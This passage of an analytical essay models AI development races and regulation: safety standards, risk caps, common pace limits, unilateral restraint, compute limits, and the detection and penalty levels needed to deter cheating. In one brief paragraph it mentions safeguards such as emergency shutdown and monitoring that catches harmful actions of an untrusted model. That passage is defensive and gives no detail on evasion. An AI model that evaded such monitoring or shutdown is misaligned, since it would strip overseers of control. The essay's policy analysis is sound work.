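The two companies couldn't reach those levels through a promise alone. Suppose they agree on them and the developer invests as promised. The specialist can then raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. That leaves the developer with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest. A law that binds both companies makes the promise credible, and each would pay up to 0.0625 to have it.

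Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation. Their result also shows why the developer might lobby for the wrong kind of regulation. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone achieves the same safety, and the developer earns 0.414 instead of 0.25.

### What carries over to a race

This model describes a supply chain rather than a race. Its one general-purpose developer gains nothing by beating the specialist, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition among several developers to future work.

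It also assumes that customers pay for safety, but they may pay very little to prevent a disaster that would fall mostly on other people. The paper points out that a minimum standard can't reduce safety work at companies that would have done none without it. The result that standards can backfire is therefore more worrying for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophic risk.

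In the two-developer race, a risk cap above the level developers had already chosen had no effect. But the model shows that when several parties contribute to the same protection, even a slack requirement on one of them gives the others a reason to do less. Rival labs that use each other's published safety research could be in this position. If a law required one lab to publish a minimum amount, the others might cut their own research.

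The argument about commitment applies more directly to AI races, where developers can also prefer a common limit to no limit, but each would be tempted to break a voluntary one.

### When a safety rule suppresses useful speed

A standard can also stop developers from taking risks that are worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines when this happens in a race between two developers.

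In every round of the race, each developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and moves the developer one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The two developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything, and the probability is proportionately lower for one that works unsafely only some of the time.

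In the model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones instead of calculating a best response. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so the payoff depends almost entirely on the prize. Let the value of a race between two safe developers be 1. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, and the model counts benefits per round, so their race is worth 1.5. They keep this only if no setback occurs. If p is the probability of a setback, the expected value of their race is 1.5 × (1 − p). Safe development is better for the two developers together if p is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

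But each developer also has to consider losing the race. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − p). If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safe development does better on average only if p is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%.

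Between 33% and 78%, developers cut corners although they would all be better off if nobody did.

| Probability of a setback | Value if both are safe | Value if both are unsafe | What developers do without a rule | Effect of requiring safe development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 1.35 | Work unsafely | Loses 26% of the value |
| 60% | 1 | 0.60 | Work unsafely | Raises the value by two thirds |
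| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | Work safely | None |

A rule is useful over a wider range when there are more competitors. With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win. The lower boundary stays at 33%.

These boundaries imply a severe form of risk compensation. Suppose p, the chance that unsafe development causes a setback, is 80%. Developers work safely out of fear, so nobody suffers a setback. Then safety research makes unsafe development less dangerous, and p falls to 60%. Developers now find it worthwhile to cut corners, so they all do, and the chance of a setback rises from zero to 60%. A rule requiring safe development would have had no effect before the advance, but it would prevent this increase in risk.

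If research lowers p further, to 20%, the same rule starts to slow developers down when the extra speed would be worth the risk. But if safe methods become nearly as fast as unsafe ones, so that cutting corners moves a developer only 1.1 steps, the boundaries fall to 9% and 70%, and requiring safe development at p = 20% becomes worthwhile. Advances in safety therefore weaken the case for a rule when they make careless work less dangerous, but strengthen it when they make careful work faster.

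### How far to trust the boundaries

The claim that rules waste benefits when the chance of a setback is below 33% depends on counting benefits per round. This suits a company that can start its next product as soon as it finishes the last one, but is much less suited to a race for a single prize. At Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, winning the prize a year earlier makes it worth only about 3% more, so unsafe development would be worth it only if the chance of a setback was below 3%.

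The model also leaves out the public. When Han and colleagues say that unsafe development increases social welfare, they mean the developers' average payoff. If a setback also did damage to outsiders worth ten times the value of a safe race, the lower boundary would drop from 33% to about 4%.

In a very long race, the final prize hardly matters. With a million rounds and no inspections, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn 2, minus the expected loss from a setback, which has probability p. Unsafe development is better for both if p is below 50%, but developers who copy their opponents' last move do better than unsafe ones once p is above 25%. When p is between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking.

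That conclusion looks fragile. In the paper's payoff table, a developer who turns unsafe in response to an unsafe opponent runs no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as any other unsafe developer, the 25% boundary would rise to 50%, leaving no excess caution to correct. The paper's extension, in which a setback ruins the opponent too, has the same effect in the long race. In later work, summarised in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), the group finds that blanket penalties can also over-regulate some short races.

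Real people don't switch as sharply as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the same speed advantage and a risk level from each region of the table. Players were no more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, although the payoffs were different, so this isn't an exact test. To match the players' choices with an evolutionary model, the experimenters had to assume that success only weakly influences which strategies spread.

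A regulator would also struggle to tell which region it was in. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used. For AI, requiring too little care is worse than requiring too much, because it may cause an irreversible disaster rather than delay a benefit.

### When some developers are outside the rule

The discussion so far has assumed that the rule applies to every developer in the race, which national laws can't guarantee. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard across national borders. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that it risks losing ground to competitors.

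The two-developer race from earlier can show what happens when a rule reaches only one of them. Limit the first developer's capability to 0.25 at S = 1 and let the second choose freely. The second developer's best response is the capability C that satisfies

1/C − 1/(C + 0.25) = 1/S,

which gives C = 0.39. The total hazard is 0.64 and survival is 53%, compared with 37% with no rule and 61% with a limit on both.

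The unregulated developer slows from 0.5 to 0.39 because it no longer needs as much capability to stay ahead. In Gan's race, the rivals of a single restrained lab also slow down, but only partly.

| Rule | Survival at S = 1 | Survival at S = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Capability limit of 0.25 on one developer | 53% | 66% |
| Capability limit of 0.25 on both | 61% | 78% |
| Risk cap of 0.25 on one developer | 53% | 53% |
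| Risk cap of 0.25 on both | 61% | 61% |

Even the regulated developer gains in this example. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 39%, but the chance of survival rises by more, so its expected payoff increases from 0.184 to 0.206. If safety becomes easier to achieve, a capability limit on one developer still turns part of the gain into lower risk. The unregulated developer offsets some of the gain by raising its capability, to 0.59 at S = 2.

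The result is the opposite in Han's short race. Suppose p is 60% and only one of the two developers must work safely. The other cuts corners, takes the whole prize and still runs a 60% risk of a setback. The total value is 0.6, the same as with no rule, and the regulated developer gets none of it. That developer might do better if it could finish the race after its opponent's setback, which the model doesn't allow, but only if the setback didn't harm it too.

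The two results differ because a less capable developer still has a fair chance of winning the first race, while the faster developer always wins Han's. In the first race, the less capable developer's restraint therefore makes the competition less intense. The argument that safety rules mean giving up the lead is strong if AI is close to winner-takes-all, but weak if second place is worth having.

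*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country gains little by giving up regulation to stay ahead, because AI spreads quickly and adversaries soon get the same dangerous capabilities. But fast diffusion would also be a problem for a national rule, since it would help developers outside the country catch up while those inside slow down.

A foreign rival also limits how long a rule can delay development. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, and Gan allows a year of delay before the rival catches up. If a lab spent that year entirely on safety research, it would cut the later danger by 94%. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, the lab would cut the danger by 76%, leaving about four times as much as after a full year.

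### Moving out of reach

A rule may also push developers or their products elsewhere. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes how this works for initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital tokens. When the United States signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, issuers had a reason to move their sales to Europe. They could do so easily because anyone could buy the tokens from anywhere.

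A frontier AI company could choose where to release a model more easily than it could move its data centres and staff. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines ways around the European Union's AI Act, notes that some people read parts of the law as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by moving themselves or their systems elsewhere.

The two-developer race suggests how tempting it would be to move abroad. If the regulated developer moves and its rival doesn't react, it raises its capability to 0.46 and its payoff by 12%, from 0.206 to 0.231. Once the rival reacts, both are back in the free race and each earns 0.184. A developer would therefore leave if it looked only one step ahead, but stay if it anticipated the rival's reaction. This comparison leaves out moving costs and the loss of customers at home, which would both favour staying.

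Rules are harder to apply to a model once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run and alter it. A rule can require safety work before release, but it may not reach the people who adapt the model afterwards. In the supply-chain example, suppose the developer has to reach 0.5 and the law doesn't apply to the specialist. The finished product's safety level is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 without a rule and 1 with a rule on both. The developer's payoff drops to 0.125, so it has good reason to object.

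Even 0.75 may be too optimistic, because the specialist in that model can only add to the developer's safety work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that adapting an AI system for better performance can undo its safeguards, especially when its weights are public.

Little formal work has studied these escape routes so far. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, AI companies and regulators, leaves both relocation and competition between regulatory blocs to later research. Developers outside a rule could also weaken compliance among those inside it, an effect that the small examples above leave out. This could happen if developers behave like participants in the AI race experiment, who tended to cut corners when they saw an opponent do so.

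### Do standards protect the largest companies?

Another objection is that safety standards entrench the leading companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $10 million audit is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Laufer and colleagues note that large technology companies have sometimes welcomed or encouraged AI regulation, and that putting every requirement on specialists could burden small firms. In the supply-chain example, a strict rule on the specialist alone moves all the profit to the developer.

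A rule that binds both companies avoids that result. Companies may support regulation because it binds their partners and rivals or because it keeps newcomers out, and their support alone doesn't show which. Asking who would pay for the rule and who could no longer enter the market is more informative.

Having fewer competitors may also reduce risk in a dangerous race. Gan estimates a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Removing one of three labs lowers risk about as much as making all three raise their safety share from 5% to 25%.

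This is a poor reason to write a rule that favours incumbents. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show what customers would lose with less competition, and it leaves out the danger of giving a few companies too much power. A risk of 53% is still enormous. Gan suggests that governments distinguish agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. That would let companies coordinate on safety without allowing them to form a cartel.

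Lawmakers often create another gap in coverage when they try to protect small firms by exempting them. If an exempt third developer joins the two held to a capability of 0.25 each at S = 1, where survival is 61%, its best response is a capability of 0.5. The total hazard doubles to 1 and survival falls to 37%, the same as in the unregulated race between two. Survival would be 47% if the limit also applied to the third developer.

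The exemption does little damage if the newcomer can't get near the frontier. A firm that can reach a capability of only 0.05 lowers survival from 61% to 58%. An exemption should therefore depend on what a developer's systems can do, not on the company's size. Many laws use the computing power used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites work arguing that developers can game such thresholds. A small company that reached the frontier while staying below the threshold would remain exempt even though its exemption had become dangerous.

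## Common limits on capability and pace

In the two-developer race, each developer added capability only to beat the other. A limit that binds every developer removes this motive, because nobody falls behind by complying. How much it lowers risk depends on how slow a pace the developers would choose together and whether they would keep to it.

### What a month is worth

In Gan's three-lab model, labs can have a strong motive to race. When every lab puts half its computing power into capability research, a lab that finishes a month sooner has better odds of winning the prize, which is worth 2.5% of its expected payoff. Collecting its rewards a month earlier is worth another 0.25%, at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year.

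Moving faster is more dangerous because the lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. If all three labs finished a month sooner, the accumulated hazard would rise by 0.083. One lab speeding up alone would cause a third of that increase, which would lower its expected payoff by about 2.8%. The gain from speeding up equals this loss, so no lab wants to change its speed.

Under a common rule, all three labs move together, so finishing sooner no longer improves any lab's odds. Saving a month is then worth only 0.25%, while the whole increase in hazard counts against it. The labs would therefore accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by as little as 0.0025. In the race, the reduction would have to be 0.083, which is 33 times as large.

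Delay helps only because labs learn more about safety in the meantime. At racing speed, another month lowers the hazard by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge but raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure to the current systems.

### The pace three labs would choose together

Gan looks for the common research share that maximizes the three labs' joint payoff. In the table, a joint payoff of 1 means finishing immediately with no danger. The joint payoffs are calculated from Gan's formulas, and Gan reports the other figures.

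| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.24 |
| Best common limit with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 0.49 |
| Best common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.79 |

The labs would more than triple their joint payoff by taking almost four times as long. That payoff covers only their own commercial interests and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

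Labs can still make progress with a research share of 0.06% because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, which gives the labs roughly three and a half times as much computing power for research as they had at the start of the race. Nearly six years of such growth is a strong assumption. If growth slowed, the takeoff would last well beyond 69 months at the same research share.

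The 12-month case matters more for policy because it accounts for a foreign rival about a year behind. It removes only 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unrestricted limit. But it keeps safety research at 5% of computing power, so any computing power the labs take from capability research goes to serving customers. As an earlier section showed, a year spent entirely on safety research would cut the later danger by 94%. A government that has only a year should therefore care a great deal about how companies use it.

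These figures all assume a 75% chance of catastrophe in the race. When Gan fits the model to a 25% chance instead, the best common limit lowers risk to 3.8%, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months by Gan's formulas. The racing hurdle drops to 0.017, about seven times the common hurdle instead of 33 times. The labs' joint payoff rises by about a fifth instead of tripling, so they would have much less reason to make an agreement. People who disagree about the danger could still agree that a common limit helps, but they would disagree about how long a delay is justified.

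The length of the takeoff matters less. If racing labs needed 36 months instead of 18, the best common limit would take 84 months and leave a 4% risk. If the delay could be at most 12 months, the risk would be 43%.

### Other ways to remove the motive

A common limit removes both the reward for getting ahead and the harm that each lab does to its rivals but doesn't take into account. Gan removes them one at a time to see which matters more. If a lottery decided who won the prize, regardless of speed, the labs would slow to a 55-month takeoff and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still affected who won, but each lab fully accounted for the danger its research posed to all of them, the risk would fall to 33%.

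Either change alone achieves most of what a common limit does, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it causes responds three times as strongly to the prize. When the starting risk is 25%, the contest accounts for about 44% of the gap between the race and the common limit, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, compared with 65% in the main case.

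Open source would remove both forces if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all the labs closer to danger, so they would slow to the same pace as under a common limit. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, which restores some of the competition. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

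### A common limit when safety gets cheaper

Labs that set their own common limit would also compensate for safer technology by moving faster. If each month of safety research produced twice as much knowledge, the best common research share would rise from 0.06% to 1.96%. The takeoff would shorten from 69 months to about 40, by Gan's formulas. The risk would still fall, from 5.8% to 3.5%.

If a regulator instead kept the limit at 0.06%, the risk would be about 1.5% under the same formulas. The limit the labs choose themselves therefore loses roughly half of the safety gain. They choose it because the harm prevented by the last months of delay is now smaller than the loss from waiting. Keeping the limit at 0.06% preserves the whole gain but requires a much longer wait.

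Racing labs would still run a 44% risk after the same advance, more than seven times their risk under the common limit without the advance.

### One company slowing down alone

Critics often say that unilateral restraint achieves nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan's results support the claim about the company's losses more than the claim that the world would be no safer.

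| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Part of the common limit's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that alone slows to the jointly best pace lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that the common limit achieves. Its own research becomes much safer, and its rivals slow down somewhat because they have one fewer competitor. But by Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff doubles. Slowing to 10% barely reduces the lab's expected payoff and cuts the risk by seven percentage points, so moderate restraint seems better for a company acting alone.

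When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With two labs, the other always slows down too, at least for small changes. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that every surviving lab keeps, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Below those levels, they speed up. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the business, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace.

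Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about leading by example. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a company that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and they can all end up better off.

The commitment has to be convincing, which is hard to achieve. In Gan's model, a lab at the common pace that finished a month sooner would gain 2.75% and bear only about 0.08% in added danger. Its rivals know this, so they would not believe a promise alone. The developer and the specialist in the supply-chain model want a law for the same reason.

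### How firms might pace themselves

The labs in Gan's model never react to each other, but companies that watch their rivals could sustain restraint without a regulator by threatening to speed up if anyone else does. The heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, but Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, saw competing incentives that could make a slowdown unlikely.

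Fudenberg and Koh work out when such restraint would hold. In their model, two firms face danger only while the more advanced one is above a safety threshold, which rises at speed g. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Above the threshold, the hazard may stay constant or rise with the leading firm's distance from it.

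Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more over time if they advance at the same speed. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to hold back.

To see what the firms would prefer jointly, start them level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If they both follow the threshold, their profits grow at g × (α − β) and they face no danger. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms face the hazard. When the hazard has the same value everywhere above the threshold, pacing is better for both if

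hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β).

Below this level, no promise or threat can keep the firms at the threshold forever. Each firm would already do better if both raced than it does by pacing, and a firm that starts racing does at least that well whatever its rival does.

A second cutoff decides whether racing can persist. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and expects its rival to race no matter what. If it slows down to the threshold's speed, it avoids the hazard for a while but loses (1 − g) × α in growth. The rival's speed doesn't change, so there is no β to subtract. Racing is therefore the firm's best response if

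hazard ≤ (1 − g) × α.

The cutoffs differ by (1 − g) × β, which is what each firm gains when the other slows down too. A firm gets this gain under a common limit but not by slowing down alone.

### Three regions

The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions. In the lowest region, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. In the middle region, each can be an equilibrium. In the highest region, pacing is an equilibrium but everyone always racing is not, because the leader would sometimes prefer to wait. The table shows the constant-hazard case with α = 2 and β = 1.

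| Speed of the safety threshold, g | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing, no universal racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.6 | Hazard below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 0.8 | Hazard below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |

The first section used a hazard of 0.45 to show that faster safety progress can lead firms to pace instead of race. It does so by raising the payoff from pacing. With a discount rate of 3, each firm's payoff from racing is 0.41 whether g is 0.5 or 0.8, while its payoff from pacing rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The firms therefore race when g is 0.5, though being made to pace would reduce their payoff by only about 2%.

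At g = 0.6, a hazard of 0.45 is in the middle region. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with a hazard that rises with distance, in which a leader that slows down against such a rival gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.345, because it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

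In this middle region, a government could achieve the most with the least intervention. If the firms are stuck in the race, a temporary limit could bring both to the threshold, and they could stay there after it expired because each would expect the other to stay. In the lowest region, the firms would start racing again as soon as the limit ended.

For hazards that rise with distance, the same regions apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive. When hazards rise this way, firms that discount the future less are also less willing to race, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later on.

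### What keeps the pace, and what doesn't

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if the leader isn't too far above the threshold. Once level, the two firms advance together. This strategy requires the leader to give up its advantage, which a real company might find much harder to accept than a limit on future speed.

Both firms could also keep to the threshold under the threat that if either departs from it, both will race forever. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g) × α, this works if and only if each firm would earn at least as much from pacing as from racing at every later level of capability. If one firm would earn more from racing at even a single later level, the firms cannot pace permanently. The threat also requires each firm to notice quickly when the other departs from the threshold, so hidden capabilities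 weaken it.

Restraint is harder to establish after firms have started racing. With g = 0.8 and a hazard of 0.45, the paper's formulas imply that firms level with each other would pause for the threshold to catch up only if they were less than about 0.08 above it. Racing for 0.4 units of time takes them past that point. From then on, the lost growth and continued danger during a pause would outweigh its benefits, so under the pacing strategy they race forever. A regulator that arrived then would have to impose a pause neither firm wanted.

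A government also can't assume that firms free to coordinate would choose the safest pace. Under some conditions in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an arrangement that leaves both firms better off than pacing would. The firms take turns at risky development, each accepting danger now in return for its own turn later.

In some models, even an enormous shared danger doesn't restrain firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The winner in that model gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning control that rivals can't later challenge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up, so it loses less by waiting. Whether danger alone restrains AI companies therefore depends heavily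 on how valuable they think second place is.

### Two kinds of safety progress

Under Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 1, a safety threshold that rises faster favours pacing, and so does a greater hazard above it. Safety research that makes the threshold rise faster therefore encourages restraint, but research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold undermines restraint.

When g = 0.8 and the hazard is 0.45, the firms can pace with no risk of disaster. If a research advance cuts the hazard by two thirds, to 0.15, it falls below the lower cutoff of 0.2, and racing becomes the only one of the two patterns that can last. Each firm's payoff rises by only about 2%, from 0.455 to 0.465, while the chance of disaster rises from zero to 14% within one unit of time and 53% within five. If the firms race forever, disaster is certain.

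If the same research also raised g to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.15 would be in the middle region, where pacing could survive. So the net effect of safety research depends on how much of each kind of progress it brings.

It isn't always obvious which kind a technique is, because many would both raise the threshold and lower the hazard above it. A way to verify that a more capable model has the goals its developers intended would probably raise the threshold. An emergency shutdown system would mostly lower the hazard above it, as would monitoring that catches some harmful actions of a model nobody fully trusts.

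A binding limit at the threshold changes this result. While the firms comply, they stay at or below the threshold, so a lower hazard above it can't lead them to a riskier equilibrium. The lower hazard would even help if the regulator had set the threshold too high or if one firm broke the rule. But it also makes breaking the rule more attractive, so the regulator needs better enforcement after such an advance than before. A faster threshold, in contrast, lets the regulator raise the limit more quickly at no extra risk and gives the firms less reason to cheat.

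All of this relies on a threshold that everyone can see. In practice, developers and regulators would have to estimate it, and developers would have an interest in estimating it high. The threshold also rises on its own in the model, whereas much real safety research happens inside the companies that would be racing.

### Limits on resources

Governments could also try to slow all developers by restricting resources they need, such as computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms.

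Whether limits on resources reduce the chance of disaster depends on the number of firms. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that number, extra resources can lower the chance of disaster because developers put more into safety as well as speed, so a tight limit on computing power would also reduce safety work. Above it, extra resources raise the chance of disaster, and limiting them helps.

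A limit on resources differs from a limit on capability or pace because it lets developers decide how to divide the resources they have left, and a developer under pressure may cut safety first. Effort floors have the reverse problem, since they protect safety work but do not limit speed.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. In the model, a cautious public project also helps, because it could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to slow down. Both ideas depend on governments choosing well, and a public project that started trying to win would add another competitor to the race.

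### What delay costs

The strongest objections to a common limit concern what people lose while they wait. In Gan's model, taking 69 months instead of 18 reduces the value of finishing for the labs by about 12%, a small loss compared with the drop in risk from 75% to 6%. But the loss is small because the discount rate is only 3% a year, and someone with an illness that better AI might cure would consider the delay a much greater loss.

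In Gan's model, labs acting together would keep slowing down until the benefit of another month's delay fell to their discount rate. A group that discounted at 9% a year would choose a takeoff of 55 months with a 12% risk, the same as labs in Gan's lottery case. One that discounted at 33% a year would still take about 37 months, twice as long as the race, and accept a 33% risk. Anyone who believes the race carries a 75% risk should therefore want a long delay even if they are very impatient. If the race carried a 25% risk instead, a group that discounted at 9% would choose about 33 months.

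A government might get some of the benefit without delaying capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Within the baseline limit on what customers lose, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. This is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But the model follows a single lab, and three racing labs would offset part of the gain by speeding up, as they did under the safety minimum.

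Waiting can also delay learning. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to launch a product now or test it first. If a firm launches, everyone learns whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A first-mover advantage can push both firms to launch too early. But each may instead hold back, hoping to learn from the other's launch, so that too few launch. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem shifts from launching too early to launching too little. When the risk is higher still, neither problem arises, because firms should wait and they do.

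A limit on deployment would make the second of these problems worse. This objection is strong for mistakes that companies can reverse, such as a medical chatbot giving poor advice. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, which could leave no chance to try again. Choi and colleagues also find that when the harm to society is large enough, it is usually best if neither firm launches early.

The companies have a large financial stake in speed. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A limit that left that computing power idle would be ruinous. Gan's limit would instead move it from research to customers, but investors who had paid for rapid progress would presumably still object.

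Foreign competition sets the tightest bound on delay. With a rival a year behind, the table's 47% is the best result this kind of domestic limit can achieve. The figure excludes any danger from the rival's own systems.

Advocates of racing treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that view, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, a country that raced to protect the year of lead time could find its rival closing in faster, while an agreement that slowed both would let each delay longer than it safely could alone.

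## Detection, penalties and the temptation to cheat

The favourable results for risk caps and common limits assume that developers obey them. That assumption is reasonable only if someone detects each breach quickly and imposes a penalty that outweighs the developer's gain. Otherwise each developer has a reason to cheat, and the race can resume while developers appear to comply.

### What a developer gains by cheating

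Take the two-developer race again, with a common capability limit of 0.25 and S = 1. If both developers obey, the total hazard is 0.5 and each expects a payoff of

1/2 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303.

If one of them secretly builds more while the other stays at 0.25, the cheater's best choice is a capability of 0.39. It then wins 61% of the time, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 53%. Its expected payoff is 0.321, 6% more than it would get by obeying.

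At S = 2, obeying the limit gives a payoff of 0.389. The cheater's best choice is now 0.59, which gives it a 70% chance of winning and the world a 66% chance of surviving. Its payoff is 0.462, 18.5% more than it gets by obeying. This limit is harder to enforce when safety is easier to achieve, because a cheater can exceed it by more before the extra danger outweighs the better odds of winning.

Under a risk cap of 0.25 on each developer's hazard, the gain stays at 6% when S doubles. The cap lets an honest developer double its capability, and a cheater doubles its own too, so their relative positions don't change.

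| | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from cheating, capability limit of 0.25 | 6% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Gain from cheating, risk cap of 0.25 each | 6% | 6% | 6% |

This doesn't make risk caps better in general, because the gain from breaking a rule in this race depends only on the hazard that the rule permits. If a regulator halves the risk cap when S doubles, survival rises to 78%, but the gain from breaking the cap also rises to 18.5%. The cap is easier to enforce only while it leaves risk unchanged, and any rule that uses a higher S to lower risk needs better enforcement than before.

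A developer is more tempted to cheat if it believes its rival is already cheating. At S = 1, it then gains 12% by cheating, twice as much as against an honest rival. At S = 2, it gains 47%. An inspector who can show each developer that the other is complying therefore reduces the temptation, even without catching anybody.

### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty deters cheating if

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

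The penalty for cheating has to be larger than the gain because detection is never certain. If a cheater only had to give back its gain when caught, it would still come out ahead whenever nobody noticed.

At S = 1, the gain from cheating is 0.018. If inspectors catch one cheater in ten, the penalty has to be at least 0.18, or about 60% of an honest developer's expected payoff. At S = 2, the gain is 0.072, so with the same detection rate the penalty has to be at least 0.72, which is 185% of an honest developer's expected payoff and may be more than a company has to lose.

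If the harshest available penalty is to take away everything the cheater would have earned, the chance of detection must reach a minimum to deter cheating, and that minimum depends on how strict the limit is.

| Chance of survival if both obey | Permitted hazard per developer | Lowest probability of detection that deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| 78% | 0.125 | 15.6% |
| 88% | 0.0625 | 24.8% |

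A regulator that catches only 10% of cheaters can enforce the first limit but not the other two. It might do better with the looser limit, because if both developers ignored the stricter one, survival would fall back to 37%.

A fine due at the end of the race deters less than an equal fine collected during it, because nobody collects a fine after a disaster. At S = 1, the world survives only 53% of the time when one developer cheats. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine due at the end would have to be about 0.34, a third of the prize, to deter cheating, compared with 0.18 if it were always collected. Penalties that take effect during the race, such as cutting off a company's access to computing power, avoid this problem and can also remove the danger.

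These percentages are for a contest in which a less capable developer still has a fair chance of winning. If the most capable developer always won, a tiny breach would raise the cheater's chance of winning from a half to certainty, and the gain from cheating would be close to 100% at any value of S.

### How quickly a breach has to come to light

A high chance of eventual detection may not deter cheating if the cheater can build a lasting lead in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh work out how long detection can be delayed before firms abandon restraint. In their pacing model, two firms can follow a rising safety threshold or race past it. They extend the model so that a new capability stays hidden inside the firm until it is deployed, after a fixed lag L.

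A firm that cheats by racing gets a head start of length L before its rival detects it. The rival then races as well, but never catches up. If the threshold rises at speed g and a racing firm moves at speed 1, the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g) × L for as long as the world survives.

With α and β as before, r the discount rate and h a constant hazard above the threshold, the payoff from pacing forever is

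P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

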